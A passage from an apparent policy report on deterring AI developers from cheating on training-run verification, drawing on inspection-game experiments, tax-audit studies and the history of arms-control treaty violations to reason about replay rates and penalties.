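According to the penalty paradox, a harsher penalty leads to fewer inspections but no less cheating if the inspector has made no binding commitment. Rauhut (2009) tested this in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* with 196 people, some of whom could steal while the others could inspect. Rauhut and Junker (2009) describe the design and results in detail in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*.

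The participants in the laboratory at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. Each group had two potential thieves, who could steal from each other, and two inspectors, one for each potential thief. When a theft took place, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points to inspect and earned 10 if the inspection exposed a theft. A thief who was caught kept the 5 points but lost 6 in the mild version and 25 in the harsh one. Everyone played 15 rounds of each version, and about half of them started with the harsh one.

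Stealing is profitable on average if the chance of inspection is below 5/6 under the mild penalty, or below 5/25 under the harsh one. Inspecting is profitable if more than half of the potential thieves steal. These break-even points are also the equilibrium rates. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds for both orders of play.

| | Mild penalty, equilibrium | Mild penalty, observed | Harsh penalty, equilibrium | Harsh penalty, observed |
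|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential thieves who stole | 50% | 54–72% | 50% | 33–52% |
| Inspectors who inspected | 83% | 48–64% | 20% | 31–56% |

Inspectors inspected less often under the harsh penalty, as the paradox predicts, though the drop was much smaller than in equilibrium. But theft also fell, which the paradox does not predict, and the penalty affected theft more strongly than it affected inspections. A heavier penalty can therefore reduce cheating even when the inspector is not bound to a fixed inspection rate.

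The same figures fit the predicted threshold less well. With a harsh penalty and an inspection rate of 42%, about the middle of the observed range, each theft lost the thief 5.5 points on average. Nobody maximizing their expected points would have stolen, yet between a third and a half of the potential thieves did. With the mild penalty and a 56% inspection rate, stealing gained 1.6 points on average, yet about a third of people did not steal. Some of them may have disliked taking money that another person had earned.

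If the paradox held exactly, each side's incentives would change only the other side's behaviour, so paying inspectors more for each thief they caught would reduce theft but not increase inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with another 200 people. Theft fell, as the theory implies, but inspections also rose. Paying inspectors by results worked better than expected in the laboratory, where an inspection never accused an honest person. It would be riskier for replay, because a bonus for every failed comparison would reward inspectors for setting the tolerance so tight that honest runs fail.

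Rauhut's 2009 article also compares the players with fictitious play, a learning rule in which a player assumes that opponents will act as they have on average so far and picks the best reply. The participants learned only slowly.

Slow learning would matter more for training runs than for rounds of a computer game. Suppose an inspector audits 20% of an operator's first 15 runs and then starts auditing 83%. An operator that averages its whole experience would need another 14 runs before its estimate of the audit rate passed 50%. At one run a month, that is more than a year in which it might cheat because it underestimates the risk. The inspector can avoid this delay by announcing the new rate, if the operator believes the announcement. If the inspector instead cut the rate from 83% to 20% after 15 runs, the operator would take 17 more to lower its estimate below 50%, so the inspector could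 save money for a while by auditing less while the operator still expected frequent audits.

### Quantal response

To explain why so many people stole when it lost them money, Rauhut and Junker simulated players whose decisions combined a correct calculation with a random number. These players behaved much like the real ones when the random part had about half the weight. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfect strategists. Perfect strategists would have stolen half the time under either penalty.

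Quantal response is a related account in which people err less often when errors cost more. They usually choose the better option, but the closer two options are in value, the closer their choice comes to a coin toss. In the most common version, the probability of cheating is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*λD*</sup>)

where *D* is the average payoff from cheating minus the payoff from complying, and *λ* measures how precisely people choose. If *λ* is zero, they cheat half the time whatever the payoffs. If it is very large, they almost always pick the better option. In a game between two error-prone players, each responds to how often the other really acts, errors included.

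With *λ* at 0.1 per point, this formula predicts theft rates in the Leipzig game of 55% under the mild penalty and 34% under the harsh one, with inspection rates of 51% and 46%. All four figures fall within the observed ranges, although the two for theft are near the bottom. The harsh penalty lowers the thief's payoff directly, and inspectors, who also make mistakes, don't cut inspections enough to cancel the effect. But four averages are weak support for a theory, and Rauhut and Junker's simpler model fits them as well.

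The main consequence for an inspector of training runs is that cheating declines gradually around the threshold instead of stopping there. In the running example, the gain and the penalty are $100 million each, a replay costs $4,000 and an undetected violation does $100 million of harm. The next table applies quantal response to an operator that knows the replay rate. It uses an invented *λ* of 0.05 per million dollars and leaves out false alarms.

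| Replay rate | Average payoff from cheating | Chance that the operator cheats | Inspector's average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | About 0 | 50% | $26 million |
| 5% | −$20 million | 27% | $13 million |
| 10% | −$70 million | 3% | $4.5 million |
| 20% | −$96 million | 0.8% | $8 million |

An inspector that aims exactly for the threshold stops only half of the cheating. Raising the replay rate from 3.8% to 10% prevents harm that far outweighs the cost of the extra computing. At 20%, the extra replays cost more than the harm they prevent. A different *λ* would change the best rate, but as long as operators make some mistakes of this kind, the inspector needs a margin above the threshold.

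Errors also change the game in which the inspector announces nothing and decides run by run whether to spend $2 million on an audit at a 5% replay rate. Perfectly calculating operators cheat in 3.3% of runs, whether the penalty is $100 million or $400 million. If both sides err with the same *λ* as in the table, operators cheat in 52% of runs under the smaller penalty and 6% under the larger. A larger penalty therefore reduces cheating when both sides err, but an inspector should not count on a rate as low as 3.3%.

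### Likelier inspections or larger fines

In Leipzig, the players' own decisions determined the chance of inspection. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, instead had a computer do the inspecting, to find out how people respond to fixed odds. In each of 30 rounds, 139 students at the University of Queensland decided whether to pay the cost of complying with a regulation or risk an inspection and a fine. They knew the cost, the odds and the fine in every round. A ball drawn from a bingo cage at the end decided which round counted for real money, and the students took home an average of 30 Australian dollars.

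Friesen varied the odds of inspection and the fine in opposite directions so that the expected fine stayed the same. In the rounds below, complying cost $5.

| Expected fine | Chance of inspection | Fine | Students who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10% | $20 | 21% |
| $2 | 20% | $10 | 19% |
| $4 | 20% | $20 | 33% |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | 49% |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| $4 | 80% | $5 | 17% |
| $6 | 30% | $20 | 79% |
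| $6 | 60% | $10 | 81% |
| $6 | 80% | $7.50 | 68% |

Compliance rose most where the expected fine overtook the cost of complying. With a $20 fine, the deterrence threshold is a 25% chance of inspection, and compliance jumped from 33% to 79% when the chance rose from 20% to 30%. This is good evidence that people respond to odds and penalties, and that their behavior changes near the threshold the formula gives. The result also fits quantal response, because about a fifth of the students still broke the rule at a 30% chance of inspection, even though doing so lost them money on average.

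For a given expected fine, the balance between the chance of a fine and its size mattered less, and mainly when cheating was profitable on average. Friesen made ten comparisons where it was profitable, each between a rarer, larger fine and a more frequent, smaller one. Compliance was lower under the more frequent fine in six, about the same in two, and higher in two. Across these rounds, each extra percentage point in the chance of inspection, with the fine reduced to keep the expected fine the same, lowered the chance of compliance by slightly less than one point. When cheating lost money on average, four of six comparisons showed no difference.

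Risk aversion explains most of this. Before the compliance rounds, the students chose between safer and riskier lotteries. By that measure, 83% were risk-averse and 4% risk-seeking, and those who picked more safe lotteries complied more. Friesen concludes that regulators should put more effort into severity. In the running example, replaying 1% of a run with a $500 million fine gives about the same expected fine as replaying 5% with a $137 million fine. The first combination would probably have deterred Friesen's students more.

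Studies of actual crime tend to find the opposite. *How to Punish a Corporation* reviews four decades of research, mostly on street crime and violence. Most studies found that stronger punishment did not deter, and some found that it increased crime. Certainty of punishment mattered more. Friesen writes that such comparisons are hard to trust because researchers don't know how many offences took place, they have to guess what offenders believed about the odds of punishment, and a rise in crime can itself bring tougher enforcement.

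Students and criminals may also have different attitudes to risk. Friesen recounts an experiment by Block and Gerety (1995) in which students and prison inmates played a game about illegal price-fixing. Students responded more to larger fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection, as if they liked risk. But the two groups showed no difference in risk attitudes on a questionnaire about hypothetical gambles.

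Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, tested this explanation with an experiment designed so that two rival explanations could not account for the results. The rivals were that offenders care mostly about the present and that people fear the stigma of getting caught. Risk-averse participants responded more to severity, as the theory implies. Risk-seeking participants should have responded more to certainty, but they did so only when sanctions were so frequent and severe that the offence lost money on average.

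This is a problem for an inspector facing a start-up close to bankruptcy, which may be both risk-seeking and unable to pay a larger fine. A small increase in the replay rate may not deter the start-up either, because the inspector would have to raise the rate past the threshold where cheating stops being profitable on average.

Friesen cites a study of industrial water pollution by Shimshack and Ward (2005) in which recent fines deterred plants more than recent inspections did. The study measured whether any firm had paid a fine in the previous 12 months, so the effect may come from plants seeing a competitor fined and concluding that the regulator will follow through.

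Deterrence can also depend on what authorities disclose about penalties. In *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, Agranov and Buyalskaya (2021) varied what they told participants about the range of possible fines for lying. Announcing only the minimum fine deterred lying better than giving full information. A treaty could do the same by stating a minimum penalty but no maximum. The advantage might disappear after a few cases, since operators would see what penalties violators received. The finding also concerns the size of the fine, so it does not support keeping the replay rate secret.

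### Tax audits in Denmark

Tax enforcement resembles replay more closely than a laboratory game does, because taxpayers make a declaration and an authority checks some of it. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, they sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

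The audits found that taxpayers evaded only 0.3% of the income that third parties, such as employers and banks, reported to the tax office, but 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported 95% of all income, people evaded only about 2% overall. A summary of the experiment, NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), attributes the low total more to the difficulty of cheating under third-party reporting than to moral reluctance.

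People who earn a lot of self-reported income may differ from employees in other ways, so the reporting system may not explain the whole gap. But the gap between 0.3% and 37% is very large, and it occurred under the same tax law and penalties.

In this comparison, the log that an inspector replays is like self-reported income, because the operator writes it and nobody else has a copy of what the chips did. The nearest equivalents of an employer's report would be a chip maker's sales records, electricity bills or the fingerprints from devices on network cables that Cankaya proposes. An inspector cannot tell from these what data the operator trained on, but they do limit how much computing the operator can leave undeclared. The Danish results suggest that an inspector with money to spare may gain more from such records than from replaying a larger share of the log.

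Being audited also led taxpayers to declare substantially more self-reported income the following year. Kleven and colleagues infer that an audit raises people's estimate of their chance of being audited again.

An operator could revise its estimate in the same way. Suppose it thinks an inspector is equally likely to audit every run or only one in ten, with a 5% replay rate in each audit. Deterrence again requires a 50% chance of exposure.

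1. Before the first run, the operator puts the chance of an audit at 55% (the average of 100% and 10%). Since an audit exposes 60% of violations, it expects a 33% chance of exposure and cheats.
2. If it complied on that run and the inspector audited it, the operator now thinks it 91% likely that the inspector audits every run. It expects a 55% chance of exposure next time and complies.
3. If the inspector skipped the first run, the operator knows that the inspector does not audit every run. Its estimate of exposure drops to 6%.

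An inspector who has promised to audit everything therefore loses much more by skipping an audit than they gain by carrying one out. Early audits are especially valuable because the operator has little other evidence by which to judge the inspector.

An audit could also teach an operator what the inspector misses. Danish taxpayers' reported income went up, so if they learned this from their audits, other effects outweighed it. Operators that run many replays of their own may be better than taxpayers at finding what an inspector misses.

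The threatening letters worked too, and those that stated a higher probability of an audit worked better. This is the closest thing to a field test of announcing an inspection rate. People believed the letters and adjusted their returns to the stated probability. But Danish taxpayers have reason to think that their tax office does what it announces, and a government may be slower to believe a rival's inspectors.

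Kleven and colleagues also found that increasing the gain from cheating, through higher marginal tax rates (the rates on the last bit of income), raised evasion only slightly. The higher rates had a larger effect on legal avoidance, which shows up as clusters of taxpayers around the income levels where the rate jumps. Operators might respond to a limit on computing power in the same way, by planning runs that stop just below it. Replay would find nothing wrong with such a run because its declaration is true. The remedy would be to count related runs together or lower the limit.

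### Letters to companies in Uruguay

Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested the theory on businesses. Working with a tax authority, they sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that together paid more than $200 million in taxes a year. The standard model, from 1972, treats tax evasion as the kind of bet that the deterrence threshold describes. Under this model, a firm should evade less if it learns that an audit is more likely than it had thought, and more if it learns that an audit is less likely.

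Letters with information about audits made firms pay more tax, but the audit probability stated in the letters made little difference. Firms seemed to react to the thought of an audit and not to its likelihood, which is why the title compares audits to scarecrows.

An inspector who announces a 1% replay rate should not expect the same compliance from a large AI developer as at 10%. The firms in the experiment each paid about $10,000 a year in taxes, which hardly justifies hiring someone to study the audit rate. An operator with $100 million at stake can pay an analyst to work out that a 1% rate exposes only 17% of violations. The threat of replay may still deter managers and engineers inside the company who never see that analysis.

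The two tax experiments gave different results on whether the audit probability stated in the letter matters. The Danish letters announced high probabilities and went to individuals. The Uruguayan letters probably described less alarming audits, and some owners may have doubted that the figure applied to them. People may distinguish a high chance from a moderate one but not a small chance from a smaller one, which would fit the evidence that they handle small probabilities badly. An inspector can avoid relying on either result by announcing an audit rate well above the threshold and making the audits visible.

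### From small stakes to large ones

Potential thieves in Leipzig started with about €22 each and lost about €16 to theft over 30 rounds, so a single theft was worth roughly 50 cents to the thief. Under quantal response, people should make fewer mistakes when millions of dollars depend on the choice. A board of directors can also spend weeks on a decision the students made in seconds. Both points suggest that an AI developer would behave more like the theory's calculating operator than the students did.

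In quantal response, mistakes are random, so they partly cancel out over many rounds. But large organisations often make systematic errors. A company that wrongly believes its fabrications stay within the tolerance will make the same mistake in every run, and higher stakes don't correct it.

The volunteers also had practice. In one of Friesen's early rounds, inspection was certain and the fine was lower than the cost of complying, so everyone should have broken the rule, but 24% of students complied. In a later round, inspection was again certain but the fine was higher than the cost, and only 4% made the wrong choice. An operator may decide only once whether to fabricate part of its most important training run, in which case the error rate of beginners is a better guide than the average over 30 rounds.

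An inspector might learn more by asking the people who would make the decision. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave environmental managers at regulated businesses hypothetical scenarios to separate their responses to the certainty of punishment from their responses to its severity. A similar survey could give managers at AI companies different replay rates and penalties and ask what their company would do. Respondents may make their employer sound more law-abiding than it is, though this matters less when comparing their reactions to two sets of odds.

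A trial like Denmark's would hardly be possible with AI developers. Suppose a regulator announced different replay rates for two groups of runs, then recomputed every run in full to count the violations. If operators cheated in 3.3% of runs at one rate and 1.7% at the other, the regulator would need about 1,500 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Frontier developers worldwide complete far fewer large runs than that in a year, and recomputing every run would cost as much as the original training. With two rival states, the regulator would also have no second group to compare.

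## What happened when states were caught breaking arms-control treaties

Arms-control treaties provide historical, not experimental, evidence of how states inspect each other and respond to cheating. From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect atmospheric tests, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the sites of a sample of suspicious events on Soviet territory, but the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow each year.

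### Three inspections or seven

In 1960 American officials settled on about 20 inspections a year, or 20% of the larger events they expected to be unable to identify. The Soviet Union offered three. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how the United States then lowered its minimum to 12 and later asked for eight to ten. In February 1963 it lowered its request to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and President Kennedy had already authorised his negotiator to accept five. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, offered two or three at the end of 1962, and went no higher.

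That February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) expected about 170 shallow seismic events a year in the Soviet Union, of which instruments could rule out 20 as nuclear tests. Suppose the other 150 include some secret tests and the inspectors choose among them at random. The table shows the chance that they visit the site of at least one test, and the penalty needed to deter cheating if every such visit exposes the violation.

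| Inspections a year | Chance of choosing a single test | Penalty needed | Chance of choosing at least one of five tests | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49*G* | 10% | 9.3*G* |
| 7 | 5% | 20*G* | 22% | 3.6*G* |
| 20 | 13% | 6.5*G* | 52% | 0.9*G* |

The real chances would have been lower. The Joint Chiefs calculated that more than half of all visits to real explosions would fail because the proposed search areas were so small. At that failure rate, the chance of exposing a series of five tests with seven inspections would have dropped to about 11%.

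The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised Kennedy, was more optimistic because inspectors could use intelligence and geography to choose the most likely sites. The Joint Chiefs refused to dismiss any event on those grounds. They argued that if Washington assumed no one would test in the Arctic because testing there was difficult, the Soviets could test there without fear of inspection.

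None of these calculations produced the number seven. When a Soviet diplomat asked how the quota depended on the number of seismic stations, the agency's director, William Foster, doubted that an exact relationship existed and said political judgments came into play, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also describes three and seven as each government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept. President Eisenhower had wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara supported an imperfect treaty because he thought having none was riskier.

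Foster also objected that a quota of three inspections really meant two, because the United States would have to save one until almost the end of the year. Dresher's 1962 game of few inspections over many periods deals with this problem. Foster's agency soon commissioned game theorists to do further work on inspection.

The United States and the Soviet Union also disputed the false-alarm rate. After a series of underground tests in 1958, the US Air Force concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than experts had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. Soviet scientists correctly rejected the figures. Burr and Montford report that the estimates were too high "by a significant factor", but the work was so secret that the error took years to find. An inspector's estimate of how often honest training segments fail replay could cause a similar dispute if the operator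 cannot check it.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev saw the inspectors as spies and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. In July 1963 he ruled out inspections altogether. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

### What a cheat has to fear

Most of this argument was about the chance of detection. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), written for the RAND Corporation, is about what happens after a violation is detected. Iklé argued that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that expects to prevent the response or put up with it. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, tested it against forty years of experience.

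Iklé considered several responses to a detected violation. Economic sanctions might restrain a cautious government but not an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect other interests. People around the world would soon forget the violation. A military response, such as resuming tests, could just restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty. In that case, the violator gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. In this report's notation, *F* is zero, so no detection probability below 100% deters cheating.

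To penalise a violation, the injured country has to leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied. Iklé thought this would require the injured country to spend more on defence and accept a greater risk of military competition. Imposing the penalty therefore also harms the country that imposes it, which gives it a reason to hold back.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and transferring biological weapons (CISSM, University of Maryland, 2013). It took effect in 1975 without any inspectors, so a government with a secret programme had little reason to expect to be caught.

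Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes the Soviet programme of the late 1960s as small and unproductive. The United States closed its own programme in 1969, and within about two years Soviet leaders decided to build a far larger one based on genetic engineering. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that it came to include five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants.

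In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and moved production to Kazakhstan. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to stop. The United States and Britain held talks and made visits to confirm that it had, but later Russian officials again denied that the programme had ever been offensive. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country when the programme expanded, had died ten years before Yeltsin's admission. The United States could not restore the balance by rebuilding its own biological arsenal, which Roberts says it had given up partly because it saw little deterrent value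 in it.

The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the violation. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes the work of the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who say Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States was still making biological weapons. According to the historians, this belief may have led the Soviets to massively expand anthrax production. Inspections can therefore reduce cheating even without a penalty, if they convince an operator that its rival is complying.

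### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared, but was unlikely to find anything elsewhere. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that inspections at the time concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

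After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The programme had run for most of the 1980s, and Baker concludes that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite earlier inspections. Replay would likewise miss undeclared training, because an inspector can recompute only what the operator has declared.

Iraq faced severe consequences. The UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, inspectors destroyed equipment and buildings, and most economic sanctions lasted until 2003. But the Council had first imposed those sanctions because Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Iraq had to admit the inspectors because it lost the war. A government that cheated without invading another country could have expected a much milder response.

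Inspectors found evidence against North Korea early. In 1992 the IAEA discovered that the country's account of its plutonium did not match the samples. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring about the 1994 agreement that froze the programme. That agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Russia's banned missile

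In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. At first, a cheat ran a high risk of detection. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

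These inspections ended in 2001, leaving each side to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. American officials believe that Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty.

American officials said Russia had deployed the missile by 2017. That December, the United States restricted trade with two Russian companies involved in the project and began research on a missile of its own. It left the treaty in August 2019, about 11 years after the first suspected tests. Iklé thought a response much like this would not deter violations. The withdrawal let the United States build such missiles again, but it also let Russia build them openly.

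### Syria's chemical weapons after 2013

In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. That autumn, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and shipped out the last of them in June 2014. Inspectors could check the declared stock but had no reliable way to find whatever Syria had left out. They were much more likely to discover an attack, since it would leave victims and traces in the soil.

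In 2016 a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, concluded that Syrian forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015. In 2017 the team held the government responsible for a sarin attack that April on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

Attributing that attack took more than six months, but the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within three days. The attacks continued. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018. The United States, Britain and France had already responded to that attack with another round of strikes. The loss of some aircraft and buildings probably mattered little to a government fighting for survival in a civil war.

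Russia, Syria's ally, blocked an extension of the joint team's mandate in late 2017. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The convention lets any member demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, but none has done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use this right against a violator with a powerful patron.

### A false alarm in Iraq

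On 20 March 2003 a coalition led by the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and they had left in 1998. In 2001 Roberts treated Iraq's continuing violation as a fact, as many governments did. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

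The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the United States after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The main accusation was therefore false, although Iraq had broken its obligations by building missiles with more than the permitted range and failing to account properly for what it had destroyed.

Avenhaus's treaty game assumes that a false alarm harms an honest state less than being caught harms a guilty one. But Iraq's government, which fell within weeks of the invasion that followed a false alarm, suffered far more than Russia or Syria did for their violations. Baliga and colleagues' work on cyberattacks implies that punishment deters only to the extent that guilt makes punishment more likely, so a government that expects an attack whether or not it disarms has little reason to disarm.

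A mistaken accusation also makes the next one less convincing. According to Roberts, many American allies had already stopped trusting US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to prove that the Soviet Union and its allies had used toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan but did not persuade critics that the factory made weapons. Replay has an advantage here because inspectors from several countries can recompute the same segment of a training run if the operator gives them all access.

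### Who inspects, and how thoroughly

These cases come from treaties with very different inspection systems. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held a two-day event at which researchers and students analysed its database of arms-control agreements. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 ways of checking compliance in 31 agreements signed between 1959 and 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues give the number of treaties as 33.)

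In agreements between two states, the parties carry out 58 of the 61 checks. In agreements among more states, the parties carry out 53%, bodies created by the treaty 26% and existing outside organisations 21%. International bodies are responsible for about a fifth of all checks but for nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that such bodies are preferable in large treaties because hundreds of states cannot easily organise inspections of one another, and because a violator finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

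*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on the strength of its verification. The score combines the number of checks, how deep inspectors' access goes, who inspects, whether a state can delay or refuse an inspection, how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover, and the provisions for satellites and other national monitoring.

| Agreement | Score |
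|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 59 |
| New START (its successor with Russia) | 57 |
| INF Treaty | 54 |
| 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | 49 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 14 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but there are large exceptions. The treaty on biological weapons, which could kill millions, scores about half as much as the one on observation flights. Wan and colleagues attribute such gaps to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, a balance that is harder to achieve among many states.

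The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and they measure how verification was designed but not what happens to violators. The INF Treaty ranks third even though its inspections had ended before Russia is thought to have tested the banned missile. Agreements with strong scores also did not always last. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, and New START lapsed without a replacement.

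The three studies draw different lessons for AI. Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting rules and inspections triggered by specific events more readily than deep access to systems and training data. Replay needs that kind of access, so it would be among the harder measures to negotiate. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments first oversee the labs directly while preparing an international inspectorate.

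Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an international body that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. It would automatically send inspectors when it detected unusual computing activity, so no government would have to accuse another. Hiring inspectors would be difficult, because international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also need frequent revision because AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work.

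### What the record leaves out

The record of known treaty violations makes penalties look weaker than they are, because it overrepresents governments that the penalties failed to deter. If ten governments decided against cheating because the penalty looked too high, historians would find ten compliant states and no evidence that the penalty mattered.

Violations that nobody discovered are missing too. Four exposed violations could mean that inspectors catch nearly everything, or that they catch one in five and have missed another 16. Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest systems of nuclear verification, but there may be failures that nobody has discovered, as there were for years with the inspections in Iraq.

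States also choose which treaties to sign. Baker reports no clear violation of any nuclear test ban in force, but the 1963 treaty covered only tests the parties could detect without inspectors on the ground. Its good record is weak evidence of how a ban on underground tests would have worked. Similarly, two states that agree to let each other replay training runs may be the ones that least intend to cheat.

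### A penalty that may never come

There are too few cases to estimate *F* or the chance of facing it, but they show that people designing a treaty cannot simply assume a penalty. The response to Russia's missile was too small, and the response in the Soviet biological case came too late to affect the leaders responsible. The larger problem was that punishment was uncertain, because it depended heavily on politics that had little to do with the violation. Iraq was punished severely after it invaded a neighbour, while Syria had an ally on the Security Council. Roberts adds that states rarely help to punish cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's violation, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's.

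An inspector can include this uncertainty in the deterrence threshold. If only a share *q* of exposed violations leads to a penalty, and the operator otherwise keeps its gain, cheating is the worse choice when *p* × *q* > *G*/(*G* + *F*). The next table gives the replay rates needed in the running example, ignoring false alarms.

| Chance that a penalty follows exposure | Replay rate if the penalty equals the gain | Replay rate if the penalty is five times the gain |
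|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| 40% | None is enough | 3.0% |
| 20% | None is enough | 9.5% |

When the penalty equals the gain from a violation, moderate doubt that exposed violations will be punished more than doubles the replay rate needed for deterrence. If the operator expects at least half of exposed violations to go unpunished, even replaying the whole run would not deter it. A larger penalty can deter an operator that has more doubt, provided that governments are still willing to impose it.

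Delay weakens the penalty further. The response to Russia's missile took about 11 years. If a government values each year's losses 10% less than the previous year's, a $100 million penalty that arrives after 11 years counts as $31 million. The inspector would then have to replay 7.7% of the run instead of 3.8%, even if the operator lost its whole gain as soon as the violation was exposed. The operator would probably keep much of that gain until the penalty arrived. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, a response has to come within months.

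Daley therefore wants the parties to an AI agreement to decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what will follow. The consequences would escalate, for example from more intrusive inspections to the loss of market access. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the operator has copied the model, they can report it but are too late to give warning. Steps that take effect without a new vote, such as a higher replay rate or a halt to chip deliveries, would avoid some of the delays seen in Syria, though a state could still refuse to carry them out.

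A company under national law is less able than a state to resist penalties. It has no veto in the Security Council, and a court can seize its assets or order it to withdraw a model. The history of treaties therefore gives less reason to doubt that violators will face penalties when a government audits its own AI developers than when rival governments audit each other.
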